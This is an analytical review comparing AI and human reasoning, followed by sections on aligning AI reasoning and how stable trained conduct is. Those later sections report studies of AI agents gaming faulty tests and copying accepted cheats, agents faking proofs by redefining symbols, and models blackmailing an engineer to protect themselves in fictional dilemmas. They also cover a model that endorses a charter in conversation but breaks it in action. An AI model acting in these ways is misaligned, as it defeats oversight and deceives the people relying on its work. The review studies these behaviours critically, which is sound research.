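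These measures would be useful for comparing models, but the description is too general to rule out reasoning. A program that proves theorems without ever making a mistake also fits it, with δ equal to 0. The function can't be a list of texts and continuations, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. A model has to compute its probabilities by some more compact method, and the dispute about reasoning is largely about what that method is. Højer suggests training small transformers on artificial data with a known logical structure. Wu and colleagues ran an experiment much like this, and the regularity their network learned was a general procedure for following variables.

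## How closely AI reasoning resembles human reasoning

Researchers can compare what language models do with what people do without settling whether following a learned procedure counts as reasoning. They disagree about how similar the two are, partly because some compare conclusions while others compare standards, procedures or errors. A system can resemble people in any one of these without resembling them in the others.

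### One sum and four machines

A pupil adds 47 and 38 in columns. Seven and eight make 15, so the pupil writes 5, carries 1 and gets 85. Sometimes the pupil forgets to carry and writes 75. When checking a classmate's work, the pupil marks it correct if every column adds up and no carry is missing. Each machine in the table resembles the pupil in only one respect.

| Machine | What it does | What it shares with the pupil |
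|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | Gets 85 with binary circuits, never drops a carry, and can't assess anyone's working | Conclusions |
| Marking program | Compares written work with a stored mark scheme and passes the same work as the pupil, but can't add | Standards |
| Column adder with a faulty table | Adds column by column and carries, but has 7 + 8 stored as 12, so it gets 82 | Procedures |
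| Slip machine | Looks up a common slip for each sum, so it always answers 75 | Errors |

The slip machine makes the same mistakes as the pupil but almost never gives the pupil's usual answer, so similar errors don't guarantee similar conclusions overall. The comparison also depends on which people are chosen, since an accountant and a six-year-old would differ in all four respects.

### Errors that depend on content

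Much of the research on errors concerns content effects, which are changes in logical accuracy caused by an argument's subject rather than its form, such as belief bias in people. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found similar effects in language models from a few years ago. According to Millière and Buckner's description of that 2024 study, models did better on syllogisms, Wason's selection task and simpler inferences when the content agreed with the logic than when the two conflicted. The models were also less confident about the problems that took people longer.

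Other researchers soon extended this work. According to *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025), models asked to pick a valid conclusion from several options favoured plausible ones, whether or not they were valid, and content also affected how models applied other rules of logic. Developers can partly avoid the problem by using another program to check the logic. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system that translates each syllogism into formulas and uses a theorem prover to check whether it is valid.

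Newer models are much better at simple syllogisms even without such help. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 syllogisms and asked whether each conclusion followed. They measured belief bias as accuracy on problems where belief and logic agree minus accuracy on problems where they conflict.

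| Model | Belief and logic agree | Belief and logic conflict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99% | 98% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 100% | 92% | 8 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86% | 58% | 28 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82% | 35% | 47 |

In the experiment by Evans, Barston and Pollard, the same subtraction gives 47 points for people, which equals the figure for Llama 3.2 3B, but the match is misleading. Half of the 160 syllogisms given to the model contained made-up words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted their conclusions as unbelievable. With that mix of problems, a program that rejected every argument without reading it would be right on 78% of the agreeing problems and 26% of the conflicting ones, so it would seem to have a bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B did reject nearly every argument, including 84% of the valid ones.

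The same goes for the Qwen model, which writes a reasoning trace before answering. It rejected more than half of the valid arguments. It accepted about 38% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions and about 44% of the other valid ones (calculated from the published figures), so its 28 points aren't evidence of belief bias. The results for the best models are more reliable. Four of them were right on at least 97% of both kinds of problem, which leaves almost no room for bias. They also usually gave the same answer when the researchers reordered the premises or replaced the words with nonsense.

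Harder problems can still produce human-like mistakes. In one problem from *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, but Sally could have a king while John has the queen. According to the theory the paper uses, people treat the "or" as a question with two possible answers, and when they hear about a king, they keep the answer that mentions one and drop the other too soon.

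A program based on this theory generated 383 problems on which it predicted people would commit a fallacy. Among 38 models, those that users rated more highly made about as many errors on these problems as the others, but a larger share of their errors were the predicted fallacies (a rank correlation of 0.36). This larger share therefore can't come only from a drop in other errors. Reversing the order of the premises also reduced the fallacies in many models, as it does in people. The correlation is modest, though, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025.

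In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people and 46 models to complete short stories about everyday situations by choosing between two options. In one story, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People often got this wrong, although they did well when the soup was on the stove. They also reasoned better about someone standing south of Chicago than south of a painting. People averaged 71% overall. When a second group was given some of the problems the first group had failed, they tended to make the same mistakes and even defended them.

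The model that best matched people, a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 12 billion weights, averaged only 61%. It tended to struggle with the same types of story as people did, with a correlation of 0.89. The strongest models on this test, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), answered less like people because they made fewer mistakes.

Studdiford and Lupyan also altered activity inside models. Neurons that responded to specific content, such as the painting, contributed more to the models' match with people than neurons that responded to a story's abstract structure. The researchers conclude that both people and models rely heavily on matching patterns. The evidence is good for the models, but the only evidence for people is that their behaviour looks similar. That behaviour could have another explanation. For example, someone who says the soup gets warmer may just assume that nobody would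 mention a stove unless it mattered.

### What people take "if" to convey

That assumption is a matter of standards because it concerns what a listener may conclude from what a speaker chose to mention. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared how 25 models and 313 people drew such conclusions from two kinds of conditional, in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish.

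Mary says that if Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50. The lawn has not been mowed. Asked whether Paul got the money, most people say no, because they take Mary to mean that he will be paid only if he mows. Mary also says that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven. John isn't hungry. Asked whether there is pizza in the oven, people are expected to say yes, because John's hunger doesn't affect whether it is there. People gave the expected answer more than 88% of the time for questions like the first and 57% of the time for questions like the second.

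Most models interpreted "if" the same way in the lawn and pizza problems. Twelve of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the truth table of formal logic, in which the "then" part of a conditional can be true or false when the "if" part is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11% of the lawn problems and 3% of the pizza problems. Eight others treated every "if" as "if and only if". Among these, Llama 3.3 70B gave the expected answer to 97% of the lawn problems and 17% of the pizza problems. Models built for reasoning did no better than the rest.

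"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the conversational reading, so a low score isn't a failure of logic. Strictly, nothing about Paul's money follows from an unmown lawn. Strict reading helps with syllogisms, but it can be a handicap in conversation. Morosi and colleagues sorted the models' replies into only true or false but allowed people a third category, "undetermined", which makes the comparison less even. People scored 57% on the pizza problems, so the human standard there isn't very clear. The firmest finding is that people change their reading to suit the sentence and most of these models, tested in late 2025, did not.

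### Comparing the steps

An answer is only indirect evidence of the reasoning that produced it, so *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares written and spoken reasoning. It lists 28 "cognitive elements" drawn from research on human thinking.

| Group | Number of elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints that hold throughout | 4 | Staying consistent; building complex ideas from simple ones |
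| Controls over the process | 5 | Judging what one knows; choosing a strategy |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | In sequence; in a hierarchy; by cause and effect |
| Operations | 12 | Checking a step; working backwards from the goal; returning to an earlier step |

They then looked for these elements in 171,485 reasoning traces from 17 models and in 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. GPT-4.1 labelled the full set of model traces. About 18,000 of those traces came from an existing collection that other models had polished, so they aren't one model's unedited work.

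A chessboard puzzle shows how human reasoning and DeepSeek-R1's can differ. The puzzle asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed. One person saw that they can't, because the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one black square and one white one. That person's transcript was 166 tokens long, while DeepSeek-R1's was 7,632. DeepSeek-R1 listed squares along the diagonal, mistakenly gave them alternating colours, and kept returning to points it had already checked. On an open-ended question about health policy, the human transcript was longer, at 2,071 tokens to DeepSeek-R1's 747, and included a web search and surprise at the person's own ranking.

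The direct comparison between people and models uses only 30 hand-labelled reasoning traces. People assessed their own knowledge in 49% of their traces, compared with 19% for the models, and used abstraction in 54%, compared with 36%. According to the paper's abstract, models rely on shallow forward chaining, or reasoning from known facts towards a goal. But in this sample, the models worked backwards from the goal more than people did. The sample therefore suggests that people monitor themselves more than models do, but the evidence about the direction of reasoning is inconsistent.

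Kargupta and colleagues also found that models used a wide range of elements on well-defined problems and a narrower range on open-ended ones, although variety was more closely associated with success on the open-ended ones. However, success on open-ended problems is hard to measure. A model judged each answer against a reference answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided the reference for problems without a checkable solution. An answer to a dilemma may therefore have been counted as successful partly because it resembled Claude's.

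Finally, they turned the patterns that went with success into prompts. A prompt might tell a model to consider what it knows, then organise the problem into levels, and then divide it up. They tried this on about 50 problems of each type per model, half of which the model had previously got wrong. On dilemmas, two of the better models improved by 60%, from about half right to roughly 80% right. But the weakest model lost more than half its accuracy on average, and every model fell to zero on design problems. Some of the improvement may also come from having a second try, since a model that can usually solve a problem will get some of its failures right on any new attempt.

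For the stronger models, the result fits Venhoff and colleagues' finding that a model can be capable of a useful kind of reasoning step but fail to use it at the right time. People with the same problem sometimes benefit from similar help, such as a printed reminder to check their work.

### Whether a trace shows the computation

Comparing traces can show whether a model and a person use similar procedures only if the model's text shows how it reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that it doesn't. They ask readers to imagine solving a problem on a whiteboard while losing their memory every ten seconds, with time in each interval to read the board, think, and add one word. Readers would write whatever they needed for the next interval, perhaps in their own abbreviations, and much of their thinking would go unwritten. A stranger who read the board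 as an ordinary explanation could easily misunderstand it.

A simple program illustrates the same point. To work out the number 42 in a mathematical sequence, it first writes 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. It calculates each new number from the earlier ones, so it needs this list, but the list doesn't show which calculation it did. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, which would mislead a reader without affecting the result.

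Experimental evidence supports this view, as do the good results of models trained on nonsensical traces. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which traces left out something that had influenced the answer, and others in which models ignored details in their own text.

But a trace does help produce the answer. A model carries information from one token to the next only through the text and stored calculations that it could redo from the text, so on long problems the intermediate results have to be in the text in some form. On Zhang and colleagues' logic tasks, the content of that text largely determined the answer. In the letter puzzles that Abdulsalam and colleagues used, a program could check each written step, and the steps did form a valid route to the answer.

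A model's reasoning trace can be part of its computation without describing that computation. The trace is better evidence of how the model did a long calculation, where later steps need the earlier results, than of why it preferred an answer it could have given immediately. Researchers can test a trace by changing an intermediate result and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

People leave out some steps when they reason aloud, and Kargupta and colleagues suggest that models write such steps out. Some of the differences the study found between people and models may therefore be differences in how much of their reasoning they put into words.

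### A model trained on human choices

Most models resemble people as a by-product of learning from text, but Centaur was designed to resemble them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers made it from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model released by Meta. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices, and wrote each one out as text. The tasks included choosing between slot machines, remembering letters and predicting the weather from cards. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number, and rewarded the model only for predicting what people had chosen. Training took about five days on one processor.

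The researchers scored each model by the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made, so a lower score is better. A score of 0.44, for example, corresponds to a typical probability of *e*^(−0.44), or 64%. The table converts the published scores this way.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
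| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A slot-machine task with three machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions from the law school test | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It kept some of its advantage on tasks it hadn't trained on, but its predictions about the logic questions were weak. That weakness matters here because logical reasoning is closer to this report's subject than choosing between slot machines is.

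Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues point out in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that it proposes no mechanism. A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur would probably have learned that pattern if the human data had shown it. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) attributes Centaur's success to being trained to agree with people, which doesn't require it to share their processes.

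One possible reply is that Centaur, once trained, doesn't predict everything equally well. In one test, it predicted human players' moves in economic games 64% of the time and artificial players' moves only 35% of the time. But it predicts people better because its training data came from people, and that doesn't explain how people choose.

Other tests have found differences between Centaur's behaviour and people's. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur acted much like people when it generated whole sequences of choices in three tasks. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which also used three tasks, found that the behaviour Centaur generated differed systematically from people's, even though its predictions were good. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from a person's, according to the University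 of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A January 2026 study, reported in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking*, argues that Centaur doesn't base its choices on what the questions mean.

Predicting one choice at a time is easier than simulating a person, because the person's earlier choices guide each prediction. Centaur is therefore strong evidence that a little training can make a model's choices more like people's, including their bad ones, but weak evidence that the model reaches those choices the way people do.

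### What AI can prove, and what it still does badly

The strongest AI systems far exceed ordinary human performance in mathematics. They solve competition problems and have proved previously unproved theorems. These results show that AI reasoning closely resembles human reasoning in its standards, because a proof counts only if every step follows rules that people laid down. They show much less about whether the procedures are similar, since a system could reach a valid proof by a very different route from a mathematician's.

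Models perform more unevenly on less well-defined work. In tests by Kargupta and colleagues, they got about 80% of story problems right but only 47% of design problems. The design figure is less reliable because it depends on a comparison with another model's answers. Most of the models tested had 32 billion weights or fewer, so larger ones may do better.

Models can also get simple questions wrong. Millière and Buckner mention variations on the old riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have failed some of these variations, perhaps because they gave the answer to the familiar version. However, much of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024 and is of little use for judging the newest models.

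People make a similar mistake when they settle for their first answer to the bat-and-ball problem, but the causes can differ. A person may stop early to save effort, while a model may stop because its training rewarded answers that passed a check and never rewarded rechecking them.

AI models may also do better at mathematics than at open-ended research because proofs can be checked automatically. A program called a proof checker tests every step of a formal proof and rejects bad attempts, so a system can keep trying until one passes. Open-ended research has no such checker, so the researcher, human or AI, has to notice when an idea is stale or a finding is minor. A model that didn't notice could easily reuse old ideas or settle for its first attempt. This explanation is plausible, but a fair test would require giving the same models similar problems with and without a reliable checker.

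### Whether people are the right measure

Poddar and colleagues ask whether developers are building human-like reasoners or formal logic engines. They may be building both, and which is better depends on the task. An argument's validity doesn't depend on how many people accept it. If DeepSeek-R1 matched people more closely in Studdiford and Lupyan's stories, it would be wrong about the soup more often. In mathematics, a proof checker is now a better test of correctness than agreement with any group of people, though mathematicians may still want a proof they can understand.

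Human reasoning is a better measure of AI reasoning when the question is about people. What Mary conveys when she mentions the lawn depends on how speakers use "if", so a model that ignores this misunderstands her, however good its logic. A program that stands in for participants in a psychology experiment needs to reproduce people's errors as well as their successes. Tutoring software has to represent the forgotten carry to work out why a pupil wrote 75, but it should carry correctly when it marks the work.

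Open-ended research is harder to classify. Nobody has a mechanical test for whether a finding is important, so people have to judge it. The best judges are probably experienced researchers, but their standards for good work are a different measure from the average performance of 142 volunteers. Those standards also apply to the finished work, so a model could meet them without working the way the researchers do.

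## What each view implies for aligning AI reasoning with human reasoning

If a model can meet people's standards without working the way people do, its developers have to decide whether how it works matters and whether they could change it. Aligning an AI system usually means getting it to act as people intend. Aligning its reasoning has the narrower aim of making its conclusions, standards, procedures or errors match people's. How much of this seems possible depends partly on whether reasoning is fixed.

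### The argument from fixity

Someone who thinks that reasoning is fixed could argue as follows:

1. How a thinker reasons depends on features of its constitution, such as its built-in rules.
2. AI systems have a different constitution from people.
3. So AI systems don't reason as people do.
4. So developers can align what AI systems conclude, but not how they reason.

Even if the first three steps are right, the fourth doesn't follow. A five-year-old who can't read lacks something that fluent readers have, but lessons can supply it. The argument also needs the premise that training can't give an AI system the features human reasoning depends on.

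Whether that premise is true depends on the feature. Training can't make a rule innate, but a learned rule can work the same way, so innateness makes no difference to how a system reasons. Training seems able to supply some built-in rules, in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's sense. One small network learned to follow chains of variables whatever their names, and another learned valid shortcuts it hadn't used before reward training. Nobody has shown that training can supply every rule people use, but these cases are strong evidence against the claim that it can't supply any.

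The premise is more plausible for responsibility. Boghossian holds that thinkers are responsible for their inferences, and that people blame a machine's makers for its mistakes. More training wouldn't obviously change whom they blame. But responsibility isn't a step in working out an answer, so a system without it could go through the same steps as a person and apply the same standards. Developers could therefore still align its procedures with human ones, even if Boghossian wouldn't call the result inference.

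The second premise must also mean more than a difference in materials. A mechanical adding machine carries digits from one column to the next as a pupil does, although it has gears instead of a brain.

If the argument were sound, developers would have to rely on checking what a system produces. This works well in mathematics, where a program can check a whole proof. Elsewhere, they can test only a sample of cases and guess about the rest. For example, partway through its training, the variable-tracking network would have done very well on a test in which the answer was always in the first line, and badly on most other tests. Knowing a system's procedure helps people predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested.

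### The argument from modifiability

The opposite argument is shorter:

1. Reasoning is a procedure.
2. Training shapes procedures.
3. So training can bring AI reasoning into line with human reasoning.

The evidence for the second premise is good, but training shapes a reasoning procedure toward whatever is rewarded. A checker that evaluates only final answers also rewards bad arguments that reach correct ones. To reward human-like reasoning, developers need a way to recognise it, but a model's written trace doesn't always show how it reached its answer.

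*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes an attempt to train the procedure more directly. Each training prompt comes with a set of principles drawn at random from a large pool that people supplied. The model drafts an answer, assesses the draft against each principle and revises it. Memorising one set doesn't help because the principles keep changing, and the researchers test the model on principles it hasn't seen. This trains a model to apply principles, but people can still inspect only the written assessment, not the computation behind it.

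The main objection to the argument is that a model's agreement with human reasoning was never really its own, because later training or a change of context can remove whatever earlier training put in. A model that reasons like a careful person today may stop doing so after an update or after reading a misleading document.

A defender can reply that the same is true of people. People who learned to solve bat-and-ball problems had lost some of the improvement two months later, and people in groups often go along with the majority. We don't usually conclude from this that they weren't reasoning properly beforehand.

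The reply answers the philosophical objection but not the practical one, which is that a developer's mistake can change every copy of a model at once, whereas a bad teacher misleads one class. It therefore matters how much pressure it takes to undo a model's training.

### How stable trained conduct is

Most experiments on this question measure how models behave, such as whether they refuse harmful requests, rather than how they reason. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared models trained to reason at length with similar models trained only to follow instructions. They tested open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on safety, toxic language, stereotyping, moral judgement, privacy, and questions about events before and after the models' training data ended.

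Each reasoning model had learned by imitating reasoning traces, through reward training, or by distillation from a stronger model. Distillation overlaps with the first method because it also involves imitating traces. The table gives averages for some of the tests.

| Measure | Instructions only | Imitation | Reward | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, out of 100 | 18 | 42 | 31 | 20 |
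| Stereotyped answers | 5% | 4% | 14% | 11% |
| Correct moral judgements | 59% | 26% | 53% | 52% |
| Refusals to make a moral judgement | 1% | 83% | 16% | 32% |
| Private details leaked, after examples of refusing | 22% | 83% | not stated | 5% |

The two figures for moral judgements after imitation add up to more than 100%, so either some answers counted toward both or the averages cover different models.

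The paper's summary chart makes the damage look more uniform than it was because it combines results from different kinds of models. It shows a fall in all six areas, including from 80% to 20% for safety and from 78% to 17% for privacy. But the safety figures come from distilled models and the privacy figures from models trained by imitation, and distillation improved privacy.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the worst regressions come from models that drifted furthest from their starting point. They measure drift by

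*D* = average of ln(*P*(*y*) / *Q*(*y*)),

where *y* is an answer the reasoning model writes, *P* is the probability that model gave it, and *Q* is the probability the comparison model gives it. If *D* is 10, a typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely from the reasoning model. On questions about recent events, the smallest imitation-trained model had a *D* of 294, compared with 8 after reward training and 12 after distillation. That fits its poor results. But on the prompts that test for toxic language, the distilled model had drifted slightly further than the reward-trained one (357 and 346), even though distillation raised toxicity much less on average. Differences also add up over a long trace, so a large *D* is a reason to test a model further and doesn't by itself explain what went wrong.

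The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each kind of training either. DeepScaleR, one of the reward-trained models, started from a distilled model, so its behaviour may reflect both stages. The results are still good evidence that teaching a small model to reason can unintentionally change its other behaviour.

Longer reasoning might also make a model easier to distract. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, tested this by giving models competition problems either as written or wrapped inside a nested scenario. They capped each model's reasoning at 0, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. The share of accuracy lost is (*A* − *A*′)/*A*, where *A* is accuracy on the original problems and *A*′ is accuracy on the wrapped ones. The results for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model were as follows.

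| Limit on reasoning | Original problems | Wrapped problems | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None allowed | 31.7% | 28.8% | 9% |
| 2,048 tokens | 40.0% | 31.7% | 21% |
| 4,096 tokens | 49.2% | 32.9% | 33% |

Wu, Xiong and colleagues call this "alignment collapse", which is a misleading name for a loss of accuracy in mathematics. More reasoning also improved the model's accuracy on the wrapped problems, though by less than on the originals, so someone with a badly worded problem would still want the longest reasoning. The exception was a logic test with nonsense text added, where accuracy fell from 80% to 73% when the limit rose from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost much less on competition problems with added nonsense. Its accuracy fell by about 3% when it didn't reason and 5% when it reasoned the most.

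They attribute the effect to attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier text. As the trace grows, it competes with the original problem for attention, and the model may lose track of the task. They also found that long reasoning often made models less reliable at refusing disguised harmful requests. Refusing such requests is closer to what most people mean by alignment.

A model can also go wrong because its reasoning starts badly. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the first 200 words of one model's reasoning about a harmful request and made other models continue it. When the opening came from the least safe of five related models, the other four's average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. An opening from the safest model raised the average for the others from 44% to 64%.

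Peng and colleagues then trained models to recover. Half of the safety-related training prompts included a flawed opening that led towards either helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The model received a reward only if its final answer was right, so it had to correct course. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers after a flawed opening 45% of the time. This rose to 79% after ordinary reward training and 99% after recovery training. Ordinary training also lowered the model's helpfulness on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 90% to 78%. After recovery training, its helpfulness on these requests was 92%, and its mathematics was no worse.

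Training with sound openings did worse than ordinary training, apparently because the model could earn its reward by following them. Adding a flawed opening to every harmful prompt worked less well than adding one to half of them, because the model got no practice at starting on its own. The results are fairly strong evidence that developers can train stability as well as conduct. They cover bad reasoning within one answer, but not later training that rewards the opposite behaviour.

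### What agents learn from one another

Context can change a model's behavior even if nobody tampers with its reasoning. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, models that use tools to carry out a task. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. It was told not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to say so if it couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

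Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When lone agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

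An accepted cheat might influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed, or simply by showing how to do it. To separate these effects, Vaid kept the cheat the same and changed the information about it in the record. Agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time. When the record also included an audit that had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated anyway. Permission therefore matters, but it doesn't fully explain why agents cheat after seeing a cheat.

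This bears on whether context influences a model by giving it reasons. An accepted cheat is some evidence of what the system tolerates, so an agent might treat it as a new premise. But a penalty is a good reason not to copy the cheat, so agents that responded mainly to reasons should have changed their behaviour much more after reading about one. The agents seem to have responded partly to the reason and partly to the example.

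Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat, but the effect mostly didn't last. Agents that had seen one cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. Fresh agents that took over with only the earlier agents' notes cheated on 39%. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Context can therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal without leaving a lasting change in the model.

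Vaid points out that people also break rules more readily when they see others do so and get away with it, which supports the reply that people are changeable too. But the models differed widely. GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time when the record contained no accepted cheat and 86% of the time when it contained one. For gpt-5.6-terra, the figures were 17% and 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test every time, so language models aren't inevitably easily led. The ranking may not hold elsewhere, since another group found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

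Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but similar cheating has happened without a planted example. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in an unproven conjecture to make it trivially true. The system saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fake proofs.

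It is harder to tell whether such a context creates a tendency or brings out one that already existed. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI agents used exploits that others had shared on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that the agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. In Vaid's experiment, 7% of lone agents cheated, so the model could also behave this way before it saw another agent do it. As with latent abilities in base models, a low rate in one setting is weak evidence of the rate in another.

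### Which human reasoning to aim for

Even perfectly stable training would need a target, and "human reasoning" could mean at least three things: how people actually reason, the reasoning they endorse on reflection, or the best available standards for reasoning.

In the Linda problem, most people judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A model that aimed to reason as people do would usually make the same mistake. Developers can train a model to do this by accident, because post-training often uses people's rankings of answers. If 85 of 100 raters prefer the wrong answer, the training rewards it.

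Reflection should remove many such mistakes. In Bishop and colleagues' course, students learned to reject bad arguments by applying rules they already accepted in easy cases. But the results of reflection depend on which arguments people hear. Stich and Nisbett made a few people doubt a correct view about coin tosses, and a persuasive model could do this to far more people. If developers use people's considered judgements as the target, they also need to stop the model from steering those judgements towards its own answers.

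The best standards avoid this problem in subjects where experts agree on them. For example, the right answer to the medical-test problem doesn't depend on how many doctors miss it. In other subjects, experts disagree or share a mistake, as Henry Coppée's textbook on logic shows.

People's choice among these targets will depend on how they explain human error. For Cohen, errors are lapses from a sound competence, so a developer should look for the pattern behind people's intuitions and filter out the lapses. On this view, what people would endorse is also what is correct. But when most people make the same mistake, as in the Linda problem, the filter may keep the mistake and discard the right answer.

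Apologists think that people reason as well as their limited memory and time allow. On that view, a model should weigh accuracy against effort as people do, but it shouldn't copy their shortcuts, because the same thinking takes it a different amount of effort. In the example of a quick and a careful strategy, a correct answer was worth 1, and the quick strategy was worth slightly more to a person after subtracting effort (0.70 against 0.65). If we subtracted only 0.10 for a model's careful thought, instead of 0.30, the careful strategy would be better, at 0.85.

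Meliorists have the strongest reason to aim for the best standards, since a model that matched current human practice would preserve errors that education might remove. The evidence on training people somewhat favours their view. It also suggests that the second and third targets are often close, because people tend to accept the correct rule once someone explains it well.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's target for its Claude models. They expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default because it learned from human text, and they think some human-like qualities may be desirable. But they compare Claude to an experienced professional who uses judgement instead of a checklist, which is much closer to human reasoning at its best than to the average person's.

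### Learning from written principles

The constitution is also a practical test of whether a model can come to follow a principle because it accepts it. Askell and colleagues try to explain their rules because they want Claude to "understand and ideally agree with the reasoning behind them", and Anthropic then uses the document in training. For this to be adoption in Birman's sense, the model's acceptance, rather than repetition or reward, would have to explain its new conduct. That condition is hard to meet, since all training works by repetition. A weaker condition would require only that acceptance, or the reasons offered for it, make some difference to what the model does.

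Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found that training on examples of good behavior worked much better when the examples included explanations. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which it could protect itself or its goal through acts such as blackmailing an engineer, and it did so 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

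A smaller set of examples worked as well, even though the AI in them faced no temptation itself and instead gave thoughtful advice to users with ethical dilemmas. Claude had rewritten each answer in this set to fit the constitution better. When the researchers left out that step, the rate went back up to 19%. The content of the answers clearly mattered, though the rewriting may have improved other things besides the reasons.

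In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which together reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without adopting its values. They found that models that recalled it better also behaved better, but this is weak evidence against the worry, because more training could improve recall and behavior separately. They also report that models gave different answers about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe.

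The benefits of the documents survived later reward training, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was a weak test of whether the benefits would last. Two other groups tried training that worked in the opposite direction.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a port where an AI clerk assigns crews to trading ships. They trained a model on documents about a charter, which sets out fair rules for choosing a crew and never mentions price. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter favoured a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training, but changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the clerk broke the charter to choose a cheaper crew. This second model followed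 the charter only 13% of the time, yet its answers in conversation showed about as much knowledge and endorsement of the charter as the first model's.

This is the clearest evidence that a model can accept a principle in what it writes without acting on it. In a related experiment with reasoning traces, models sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheaper crew. The medieval logicians' distinction fits well, since the explicit theory stayed the same while the practice changed.

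But the 2% figure overstates how easily the model changed. The other 98% of the examples fitted both motives, so only the 164 showed which should take priority. A human trainee who had read the charter might reach the same conclusion after watching the manager ignore it every time following it cost money.

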